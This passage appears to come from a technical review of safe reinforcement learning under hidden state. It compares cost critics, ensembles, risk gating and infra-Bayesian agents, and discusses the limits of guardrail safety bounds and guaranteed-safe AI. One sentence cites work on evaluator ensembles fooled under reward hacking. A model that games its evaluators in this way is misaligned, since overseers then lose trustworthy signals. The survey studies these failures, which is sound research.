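| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

In the AAMAS 2026 version of their paper, Bethell and colleagues claim about 40% fewer safety violations. This is close to the 37% fall in average cost on CarButton1, from 9.50 for the agent with no safety mechanism to 6.02 for USC. Compared with the conservative critic, USC had 8% higher cost and 16% higher reward on CarButton1, and 3% lower cost and 19% higher reward on CarButton2. So the gain over earlier safety critics on these two tasks is mostly in reward, which the method was designed to recover. USC still exceeded the cost limit on four of the six tasks, although only barely on CarGoal2.

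The other headline figure, an 83% lower error in the cost gradient, comes from CarGoal2 alone. The error was 0.58 for the standard critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for USC. These numbers support the claim that uniform pessimism distorts the gradient. They are weaker evidence that this distortion causes the loss of reward, because reward on the same task was higher with the conservative critic than with the standard one (8.65 against 7.54), even though its gradient error was more than three times as large.

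Refinement seems to provide much of the safety. Without it, the cost on CarButton2 was 8.02 instead of 6.32, with almost the same reward. On HalfCheetah, refinement reduced the cost from 0.62 to 0.20 but reduced the reward from 6.64 to 3.76. Training took up to twice as long as with the other methods.

The final policies were less safe than the training averages suggest. In ten test runs per task, USC's average cost was 20.3 on CarGoal2, 15.9 on CarButton1 and 13.6 on CarButton2, each against a limit of 5. The unconstrained agent's cost on CarGoal2 also rose, from 5.4 in training to 41.8 in testing. But USC completed the task in every run, while the agent with the conservative critic succeeded in 70% of runs on CarButton1 and 80% on CarButton2. The agent with the standard critic had zero cost on CarButton2 but never pressed the right button. Because an agent can achieve a low cost by doing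 nothing, cost should be reported with reward or success rate.

USC has a cost limit but no posterior over world models, and its authors leave partial observability to future work.

### The highest of four cost critics

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) takes the maximum over an ensemble, and some of its tasks hide the state. The agent learns once, across many training tasks, and then adapts to a new task by reading its own history of observations, rewards and costs, without changing its parameters. In SafeDarkRoom, a grid world, the agent sees only its own position and has to work out where the goal and hazards are from the rewards and costs it has received. The goal and hazards are mostly near the centre of the map in training tasks and mostly near the edges in test tasks.

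The shield works on top of an existing agent of this kind, called SCARED. Four cost critics read the same summary of the history, and the shield uses the highest of their estimates, Q⁺. With B as the part of the cost budget that the agent hasn't yet spent in this episode, the shield multiplies the probability of each action a by

$$\exp\bigl(-\max\{0,\; Q^+(a) - B\}\bigr)$$

and rescales the results. An action that fits within the budget keeps its full weight, and one that would overspend by 1 in the critics' units keeps 37% of it. The deployed version first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, which offsets some of the pessimism.

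Kwon and colleagues varied the number of critics on SafeDarkRoom:

| Agent | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shield with four critics | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Shield with two critics | 0.836 | 1.360 |
| Shield with one critic | 0.770 | 1.240 |
| Four critics' training, no shield | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| SCARED | 0.625 | 1.660 |

The more pessimistic agent, with four critics, earned 17% more reward than the agent with one, and its safety cost was 26% lower. However, the agent with two critics had a higher safety cost than the agent with one. A single critic already beat SCARED on both measures, so the shield and the training that supports it account for much of the improvement over SCARED.

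The ablation doesn't isolate the contribution of the maximum. The agents also use their critics during training, and the published algorithm trains as many reward critics as cost critics, so changing the number may alter more than the final estimate. A cleaner test would keep four critics and replace the maximum with their average. Kwon and colleagues made that comparison only for the critics' consistency, measured by how often the predicted cost was at least as high as the observed cost of the next step plus the predicted cost from there onwards. Taking the maximum raised the pass rate from 67% to 72% on SafeDarkRoom and from 79% to 90% on a driving task, but lowered it slightly on two of the other three tasks. The maximum raises the later prediction as well as the earlier one, so it doesn't guarantee that the earlier one is high enough. Disagreement between critics can also be a poor signal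 of risk.

Comparing the shield with a simpler rule that penalises predicted cost however much of the budget is left helps explain where reward is lost. At equal strength, the shield earned a reward of 0.769 with a cost of 1.750, while the simpler rule earned 0.633 with a cost of 1.833. Avoiding a cost that the budget allows gains nothing under the constraint and can rule out the quickest route to the goal. At five times that strength, however, the simpler rule earned more reward than the shield (0.434 against 0.382) but had a higher cost (1.379 against 1.057).

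The second result comes from HalfCheetah, where the robot sees its state and only the target speed varies between tasks. The shield cut the average cost from 1.84 to 0.35 and the return from 253 to 154, a 39% loss. The cost budgets ranged evenly from 0 to 5, with an average of 2.5, so the shielded agent used about a seventh of its allowed cost. In about 20% of decisions, none of the sampled actions passed the shield's test, and sampling 16 actions instead of one hardly changed this. In such situations, the shield has a version of the flat-slope problem. If every action appears to exceed the budget by the same amount, the penalties cancel when the shield rescales the probabilities, and it no longer favours the safer actions. Kwon and colleagues link the excess caution to errors in the learned representation, which were at least five times as large on HalfCheetah as on the other tasks.

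On the remaining locomotion task, Ant, the shield raised the return from 248 to 324 and lowered the cost from 1.34 to 0.34. The method has a cost limit and handles hidden states, but under its only theorem the cost can exceed that limit by up to the sum of the critics' and the model's errors, which nobody knows in advance.

### Letting predicted risk set the pessimism

If uniform pessimism wastes reward, an agent could save it for dangerous moments. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, train a separate predictor of ρ, the risk that an action leads to a safety violation in the near future. The agent also has an ensemble of critics for reward. It values each action at

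$$Q^{\text{gate}} = (1-\rho)\,\max_m Q_m + \rho\,\min_m Q_m$$

so that a safe-looking action gets nearly the highest estimate in the ensemble and a risky one nearly the lowest. If the critics' estimates range from 6 to 10 and ρ is 0.2, the value is 9.2. The agent replaces a belief state with a window of recent observations and actions, which covers 24 minutes in the glucose task.

A second rule limits the effect of this interpolation. The agent considers only actions with a risk of at most 0.25, and if there are none, it ignores the critics and takes the action with the lowest risk. The value of any action it considers is at most a quarter of the way from the highest estimate to the lowest. The lowest estimates therefore have little influence on the agent's choices, and the threshold probably provides most of the protection. This fits the finding that the number of critics made little difference,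 whereas a higher threshold substantially increased the time patients spent with low blood glucose.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of task with hidden state. In a diabetes simulator, the agent chooses insulin doses without knowing when the patient has eaten. In navigation tasks, it has only limited local observations. The glucose columns below give the share of time in the target range and below 70 mg/dL for ten virtual patients over 14 days. The last two columns give reward and cost on the navigation tasks. PCPO is a constrained algorithm related to CPO, and Safe-PPO is a glucose controller.

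| Method | Adults: in range / too low | Adolescents: in range / too low | PointGoal1: reward / cost | PointCircle1: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 77.3% / 2.2% | 65.7% / 13.8% | 11.4 / 110 | 25.2 / 278 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0% / 1.9% | 66.3% / 13.3% | n/a | n/a |
| PCPO | n/a | n/a | −0.7 / 6 | 3.1 / 52 |
| Belief-state planning | 74.4% / 11.6% | 56.9% / 10.0% | −0.7 / 102 | 9.5 / 237 |
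| Risk gating | 82.0% / 4.2% | 71.6% / 11.2% | 5.4 / 37 | 10.9 / 106 |

Risk gating kept both groups of patients in range for longer than any other method, and it ran about nine times as fast as belief-state planning. But adults spent about twice as long with dangerously low glucose as they did under Safe-PPO or even plain PPO. Their overall gain came from spending less time with high glucose. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse low glucose is than high glucose, but time in range weights the two equally.

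On the navigation tasks, Liu and colleagues emphasise the ratio of reward to cost, on which their method ranked first. This ratio doesn't account for a cost limit, so an agent with twice the reward and twice the cost would score the same. Risk gating exceeded the usual limit of 25 by about 50% on PointGoal1 and reached more than four times the limit on PointCircle1. PCPO met the limit on PointGoal1 but got no reward, so no method in the comparison was both useful and safe. Two other baselines, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, have identical scores on both tasks, which raises doubts about how independent the comparisons are.

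A prediction of near-term risk, like the guardrail's check on single actions, can miss danger that builds slowly. Insulin acts with a delay, so how far ahead the method predicts matters a great deal. The method has no posterior and no limit on total cost.

### The case against conservatism

Ni and colleagues make the more basic objection that an agent avoiding whatever it is unsure about can never find out that it was wrong. They illustrate this with a two-armed bandit. The first arm pays out half the time. The second arm's payout is unknown because the dataset contains only pulls of the first. An ensemble of reward models trained on these data agrees about the first arm and disagrees roughly ten times as much about the second.

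A conservative agent subtracts a multiple of this disagreement from each arm's predicted reward. If the multiple is large enough, the agent always pulls the first arm, however much reward the second one gives. The Bayesian agent maximises its average reward over the ensemble and remembers what happens during the test, so it tries the second arm briefly and then settles on whichever seems better.

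A simple rule shows why this helps. Suppose the agent has 100 pulls, tries the unknown arm ten times and stays with it only if it gives more than five rewards. If the arm gives a reward 1% of the time, the agent collects about 45 rewards instead of the 50 it would get from the first arm. If the arm gives a reward 99% of the time, the agent collects about 99. The possible loss is small and the possible gain is large, as Ni and colleagues found in their experiments with five reward rates. The advantage is greatest when the data come from poor behaviour, because the dataset then probably lacks the best action.

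Pessimism is harder to avoid in larger problems. An agent that learns from fixed data tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, and conservative methods suppress this with penalties and short simulations. NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues' algorithm, uses long simulations instead. After H simulated steps, the critic's estimate of the remaining reward is multiplied by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 after five steps and 0.13 after 200, so in a long simulation most of the value comes from the world model's predicted rewards rather than from the error-prone critic. NEUBAY typically simulates 64 to 512 steps, using the ensemble's disagreement as a measure of uncertainty and stopping early when it becomes too large.

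Ni and colleagues evaluated NEUBAY on 33 datasets from two standard benchmarks, D4RL and NeoRL. They report that it generally matched or beat the leading conservative algorithms and set a new best score on seven datasets. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. These results show that learning from fixed data does not always require pessimism. Pessimism may still be useful, since conservative methods remained competitive on many of the other datasets.

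### Irreversible harm

In the bandit, a bad pull loses the Bayesian agent at most one reward, and the agent can use what it learns in its remaining pulls. Suppose the posterior gives a weight of 4% to a model in which the first pull of the unknown arm destroys the robot and ends its rewards. In the other 96%, the arm's payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The rule with ten trial pulls then earns about 58 rewards on average, compared with 50 for staying with the first arm. An agent that maximises average reward would therefore try the unknown arm, even though destruction would leave it no pulls in which to use what it had learned.

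A 5% limit on the average risk of destruction wouldn't change the decision, whereas a worst-case critic would rule out the action if its plausible set included the destructive model. The two approaches differ in how much protection they give against a 4% possibility, and a benchmark that scores only reward can't show which level of protection is right.

NEUBAY's setting also leaves out part of the safety problem. Ni and colleagues assume the agent already knows which transitions end an episode, so although a fall or a crash may reduce its future reward, it never has to learn what counts as one. They acknowledge that conservatism reduces unsafe extrapolation, but object to its effect on average performance and generalisation.

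Their argument is compatible with a worst-case limit on harm. An agent can average its models' reward predictions and use their highest cost prediction, much as SBSRL uses the mean dynamics for reward and checks the cost limit in every sample. In the modified bandit, this agent would still refuse the unknown arm, losing about eight rewards per run on average. The loss would continue until the agent got evidence about the arm from another source, such as a technician who inspects it.

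## When the method fails: wrong model sets, shared errors and short memory

In the modified bandit, the worst-case agent gave up some reward but stayed safe because its list of models included the one in which the unknown arm destroys the agent. If the list is wrong, a cautious agent can still be unsafe.

### The true model is missing

Suppose the robot's microphone is in worse condition than its designer expected and picks the correct side only 55% of the time. The list contains only the clear, dusty and muffled microphones, so the robot waits for a lead of five and its worst-case critic estimates the risk at 4.3%. The real risk is 27%, more than five times the limit.

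More data would only make the robot more confident in the wrong number. If it tests the microphone on 100 pairs of doors where it knows the answer, about 55 hisses will come from the correct side. All three models fit this result badly, but the muffled one fits best, so its weight typically rises from 5% to more than 99%. Bengio and colleagues explain that when observations are independent and the true theory is not in the set, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the lowest relative entropy (KL divergence) to the true one. These theories predict the observations best, but they may predict harm badly. Here the closest model is wrong by ten percentage points about each sound and by a factor of six about the risk.

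The posterior compares the listed models only with one another, so a designer needs a separate test of whether any of them fits. Over 200 test hisses, the muffled model predicts about 130 correct ones, give or take seven, so a count of 110 would be a clear warning. This test works only for predictions the robot can check safely.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 draft that LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written posts, uses this problem to object to the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues. If the true theory is missing from the model set, the bound gives no guarantee, not even a weaker one. To rule this out for a system with open-ended uses, designers would have to verify that its world models are adequate for predicting harm. The draft argues that this is circular, because verifying that is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve.

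The draft is right about the theorem, but the risk grows gradually as the list gets worse. With an accuracy of 0.64 instead of 0.65, the lead-of-five rule has a risk of 5.3% instead of 4.3%. The difference can be bounded in advance. Two such microphones can give the same sound on all but 1% of listens, and the rule takes about 15 listens, so the two risks differ by at most 15 percentage points. This bound is loose, but it shows that a small error in the model adds only a limited amount of risk. Vignola and colleagues lower the cost limit to allow for this kind of error.

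A listed model doesn't even have to be close to the truth if it errs on the pessimistic side. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that a system stays safe as long as the worst prediction in its set is at least as pessimistic as the truth for every state and action in the region the agent uses. For example, the robot's list doesn't include an accuracy of 0.7, but the risk at that accuracy is 1.4%, well below the 4.3% the robot allows for.

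Designers could therefore add deliberately bad models, but this can greatly reduce the robot's reward. Adding a model with an accuracy of 0.55 raises the required lead from 5 to 15. Even with a clear microphone, the robot would then listen about 21 times, and its reward would fall from 2.9 to −11.4, which is worse than if it left both doors shut.

Another reply to the circularity objection is that the models need to be right about only a few things. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves that an AI system meets the specification within the model. In the comments on the LessWrong post about the paper, a defender argued that the model has to predict only the variables in the specification, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling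 the climate. A sceptic answered that those variables may depend on almost anything else, and that conservatism can't replace the ability to predict. For example, a model that can't distinguish safe code from code with a hidden vulnerability would have to forbid all code.

The circularity objection seems strongest for systems with open-ended uses. For the steam-pipe robot, an engineer can measure how bad microphones get and add a margin.

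### Sets of probabilities inside a hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses do not describe the environment completely. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, such as "the accuracy is between 0.55 and 0.85, and nothing more is known". The agent values each policy by its lowest expected reward across this set, rather than by an average over the set.

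Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. Each member of a set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ a scale factor and b a fixed amount of reward. If f is the total reward of a history, the member's value is λE_μ[f] + b. After an observation, the agent changes each pair as follows:

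$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\longmapsto\; \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)f]\bigr)$$

L is one for histories that agree with the observation and zero for the others, so the first part keeps only the histories that are still possible. The second part adds to b the member's expected reward from the histories that did not happen. The agent then rescales the whole set.

Keeping track of reward from histories that are no longer possible stops a worst-case agent from changing plans for no good reason. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to turn red or green. Under model A, a plan earns 4 after red and 0 after green, and under model B it earns 2 and 10. The averages are 2 and 6, so A is the worst model. If the lamp turns red and the agent counts only the rewards after red, B becomes the worst model, and the agent may abandon the plan it had judged best. If it still counts the rewards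 after green, the averages remain 2 and 6, and A is still the worst model.

Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on a two-armed bandit whose arms pay out 30% and 70% of the time. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior on which arm is better, but no prior on whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world.

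| True worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When almost all the worlds were risky, the agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But when almost all were safe, it lost far more reward than a Bayesian with the right prior. Every agent's list included both safe and risky worlds, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a model is missing. It shows that ignoring the weights helps in the first case and hurts in the second, as it would with any worst-case rule that kept the risky world in its set.

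The implementation also covers only stateless problems, where the agent's actions have no lasting effect on its situation. It cannot yet plan over several steps or track a changing hidden state, so it does not work on the POMDPs studied in this field. Aryal and colleagues name multi-step problems as future work.

The theory is still a long way from a general guarantee. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a forum post, shows that good behaviour inside a class of models implies little about behaviour outside it. For example, an agent could learn to do well in every finite POMDP in which it can always get from any state to any other, yet still take the worse of two actions as long as its observations mark out the square-free numbers (those not divisible by any square greater than one). Every POMDP in the class gives a long run of this pattern almost no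 probability, so the defect barely affects the agent's performance there, but an environment outside the class might produce exactly this pattern. The post's author considers the infra-Bayesian guarantees that researchers can currently prove "pretty weak", but thinks it plausible that the theory brings a solution closer.

### Models that share an error

Having many models doesn't help if they all share the same error. The robot's three models all assume that each hiss is independent evidence. Suppose the microphone is clear but has an echo, so that every later hiss repeats the first. The robot then always hears five identical hisses and opens the other door. Its risk is the 15% chance that the first hiss was wrong, but the worst-case critic's estimate is still 4.3%.

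Adding microphones with other accuracies between 0.65 and 0.85 would not change that number. The data make the problem worse, because five identical hisses are most likely under the clear model. A single run of them reduces the muffled model's weight from 5% to 1.5%. With a β of 0.98, for example, the robot would then drop the muffled model and shorten its lead to three.

Learned models can share errors because of how designers build them. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines an ensemble for robot control in which five small output networks read the same internal state, so their spread cannot reflect any uncertainty that this state doesn't already carry. Training five complete networks from separate starting points improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of two, measured 100 steps ahead on only four independent trajectories. Separate training still can't reveal an error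 that comes from the type of model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about committees of evaluators. If all members respond to the same misleading feature, their average shifts without any disagreement.

In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested ensembles in a navigation POMDP. A simulated robot crosses a ten-metre square with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. It measures distances with a 32-beam laser scanner but does not observe how the obstacles move. Wang trained four types of world model on the same 200 episodes. At every step, a planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions and favoured the one that ended closest to the goal. The robot then ran for 200 episodes with each type of model.

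| World model | Prediction error | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state-space model | 0.72 | 12% |
| Neural network without a physics formula | 1.47 | 14% |
| Physics formula with a learned correction | 1.18 | 18% |
| Ensemble of three models with a formula and a correction | 0.90 | 38% |

The gap between 38% and 12% partly reflects different architectures, so it is fairer to compare the ensemble with a single model of the same kind, which led to collisions in 18% of episodes. Using three models instead of one still raised the collision rate from 18% to 38%, even though it made the predictions more accurate. This may be partly because the planner used the average of the three predictions, which can describe a movement to which none of the models assigns a high probability.

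Wang then added a penalty for plans on which the models disagreed. Collisions rose from 26% of episodes without the penalty to 34% with the strongest version. The 26% does not match any of the four models above, and with 200 episodes per setting, the eight-point rise could be partly chance. But the penalty didn't help, while a penalty for getting close to an obstacle cut collisions to 1% and a small network trained on past collisions cut them to 14%.

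This happened because the models disagreed most in open areas with little data and agreed about moving obstacles once the scanner had picked them up. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was 0.11 overall and slightly negative near moving obstacles. The penalty therefore steered the robot towards predictable places, which were not always safe.

This is only indirect evidence about worst-case critics, because Wang tested an ensemble in planning, not a maximum over cost critics. The planner's only cost for collisions was the disagreement penalty being tested. If all three models predict a crash, that penalty is zero, but a worst-case critic would count the crash and reject the plan. The critic fails only if every model fails to predict the crash. The result is more relevant to the image version of ActSafe, which also penalises disagreement, although ActSafe adds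 that penalty to a predicted cost. Wang limits the conclusion to partially observable problems with abrupt costs.

Wang's analysis also divides a model's error into a part that is the same for every candidate plan and a part that differs between plans. This division may matter more for cost limits. Hidden variables, such as an unknown amount of friction, mostly produce the shared part. That part is harmless if the agent only has to rank its plans, since a model that underestimates every cost by 10 still puts the safest plan first. But a cost limit is an absolute number. With a limit of 25, the agent would accept a plan with a true cost of 34, because the model's estimate is 24.

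### Five networks or a million

The sceptic in the *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discussion doubted that sampling more models would solve this. The sceptic asked why five draws from a Bayesian posterior would help if an ensemble of five neural networks doesn't, and how an agent that needs a million draws could ever act while being cautious about all of them.

The defender agreed that small ensembles don't seem to help much in unfamiliar situations, and answered the second question by arguing that models that differ in most details can still share the features that matter for safety. For example, any particular floor plan may have a probability of less than one in a million for a randomly chosen building, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof.

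That answer works well for an average but less well for a maximum, because a worst-case critic needs every model in its set to agree, and a set of a million floor plans could easily include one without a door. The agent could discard improbable models, but it might then discard the true one, which is why the posterior floor of Bengio and colleagues matters.

The two also disagreed about what Bayesian methods add. The defender accepted that a Bayesian learner whose prior matches that of neural networks would behave much like a very large ensemble, but thought it might still need less computation, make guarantees easier to prove, handle very improbable events better, or have a prior that people can understand and change. The sceptic thought that only an understandable prior mattered, and that an ensemble of understandable models would provide most of the benefit without Bayesian methods.

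The sceptic is right that a single model with an echo would protect the robot better than a million draws from a list of models without one. But the sceptic is too suspicious of small ensembles in familiar conditions. In tests by Vignola and colleagues, checking the limit in each of five networks kept agents safer than checking it only on average.

### A memory that is too short

Even with the right model, a cost estimate can be wrong if it depends on a shortened history. Zaccaria and colleagues analyse agents that remember only a window of the last l actions and l + 1 observations. They treat each window as a state in a simpler decision problem and compute the belief about the hidden state as if the run had begun at the start of the window. A policy that meets the cost limit in this simpler problem may exceed it in the real one.

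For example, suppose a corridor leaks in 10% of runs, and a lamp flashes once at the start of each of those runs. The robot gets a reward for entering the corridor and a cost of 1 if there is a leak. It remembers only its last four observations. After a flash, the robot waits until four dark observations have pushed the flash out of its memory, then enters. The simpler problem treats those four observations as the start of a new run, where a dark lamp means no leak, so it predicts a cost of zero. The true expected cost is 0.1. A longer memory would only make the robot wait longer before entering.

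To limit this error, Zaccaria and colleagues assume that old information loses its importance at a steady rate. Take any two histories and add the same action and observation to both. The difference between the two beliefs about the hidden state must then shrink by at least a factor of 1 − κ. If V̂_c is the cost in the simpler problem, and the cost per step is between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$\bigl|\,V_c(\pi) - \hat V_c(\pi)\,\bigr| \;\le\; \delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

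for every policy π that acts on windows. The remedy follows directly. If the agent uses a limit of d − δ(l) in the simpler problem, every policy that passes also meets the original limit d.

How practical this is depends on κ. With γ = 0.9, the total cost is at most 10. If κ = 0.9, a window of three steps gives an error of at most 0.2. In a problem with five possible observations and four actions, there are 40,000 such windows, which a computer can handle. If κ = 0.2, the window must be 24 steps long to keep the error below 1, and the number of windows is about 8 × 10³¹. With a shorter window, δ(l) might exceed d, and no policy could then meet the reduced limit.

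Zaccaria and colleagues tested windows of different lengths on a seven-by-seven grid, where the agent sees one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", instead of its position. Longer windows brought both the reward and the constraint violation closer to their ideal values. The experiment used exact values for each policy in the simpler problem, so it separates the effect of memory from errors in learned critics.

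The assumption fails for anything hidden that never changes, such as the leak, the side with the steam, or the index of the true model in the larger POMDP. For a worst-case critic, it is better to apply the bound to each listed model separately and subtract the largest δ(l) from the limit. Each model then needs its own κ, and a model with a fixed hidden fault may not have one.

The best response is to evaluate the short-memory policy in the full POMDP, as rfPG already does for reward. In the corridor example, this calculation would return the correct risk of 10%, and the robot would reject the policy. A short memory would still reduce reward, but it would no longer cause violations to be missed. This exact calculation isn't feasible for large or learned models. The bound also doesn't cover the recurrent networks in LAMBDA and its successors, since they learn to compress the history instead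 of cutting it off.

### Harm that the cost leaves out

Suppose opening the safe door sends steam into the next room, where a technician is working. If the cost signal counts only damage to the robot, every model gives this door a cost of zero, so the worst-case critic rates it as safe. Adding models or data does not help, because all the models use the same definition of cost.

Bengio and colleagues don't work out how to produce data about harm, which they leave to future work. They suggest that a system could keep several interpretations of a written safety rule on its list, so that it doesn't commit to a wrong one. Using the worst case would then protect the technician if at least one interpretation covered injuries to bystanders.

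Even a good definition of harm is useless if the models can't tell when it applies. A LessWrong writer presenting the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues concedes that estimating harm probably requires solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report accurately what it has inferred about things that people cannot easily check. In the *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discussion, the sceptic argued that this problem accounts for almost all the difficulty and that Bayesian methods don't reduce it. The defender suggested training a network to predict the relevant variables directly, but admitted that people might not trust such a network very much without a further guarantee.

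Using several definitions of harm also makes the agent more cautious, perhaps permanently. If no sensor in the next room records injuries, no observation can rule out any of the definitions.

### Caution that blocks learning

A worst-case agent avoids any action that looks dangerous under even one plausible model, but taking that action may be the only way to rule the model out. The robot that suspects swapped wiring could find out by opening one door. With a 5% limit under both wirings, it can open a door in at most one run in ten, so it needs at least ten runs on average to find out. A 1% limit raises this to at least 50 runs, and with a limit of zero the robot never finds out.

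The bandit experiment of Aryal and colleagues shows the same problem. When almost all the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times at a loss of 0.4 each time. In another test, the agent was given only a range for how often each arm pays out: 30% to 70% for the first and 40% to 80% for the second. It always chose the second, and would do so even if the first kept paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct when an adversary could change the payouts at any moment, but it wastes reward when the environment stays the same.

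Safe exploration offers a partial answer. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes an agent that tracks two sets of policies. The pessimistic set contains policies that are safe under every plausible model and return the system to a known safe region. The optimistic set contains policies that are safe, with some margin, under at least one plausible model. The agent explores only with policies from the pessimistic set. As the data rule out models, this set grows, and after a limited number of rounds it includes every policy that is truly safe by the chosen margin. The agent can thus become less cautious without taking an action that is unsafe under any plausible model.

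This works if safe actions provide the missing information, but they may not when the state is hidden. For example, listening is safe but never reveals swapped wiring. Bengio lists avoiding massive overestimates of harm as an open problem for his guardrail.

Sometimes there is no safe way to learn. The post on infra-Bayesian guarantees gives an example with two possible environments. In one, a certain first move leads to the best outcome forever and any other move leads to the worst. In the other, the results are reversed. No policy does well in both, and according to the post, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of how an agent should handle such traps. The agent needs outside information, such as a mentor's demonstration or a technician who opens the panel and checks the wiring.
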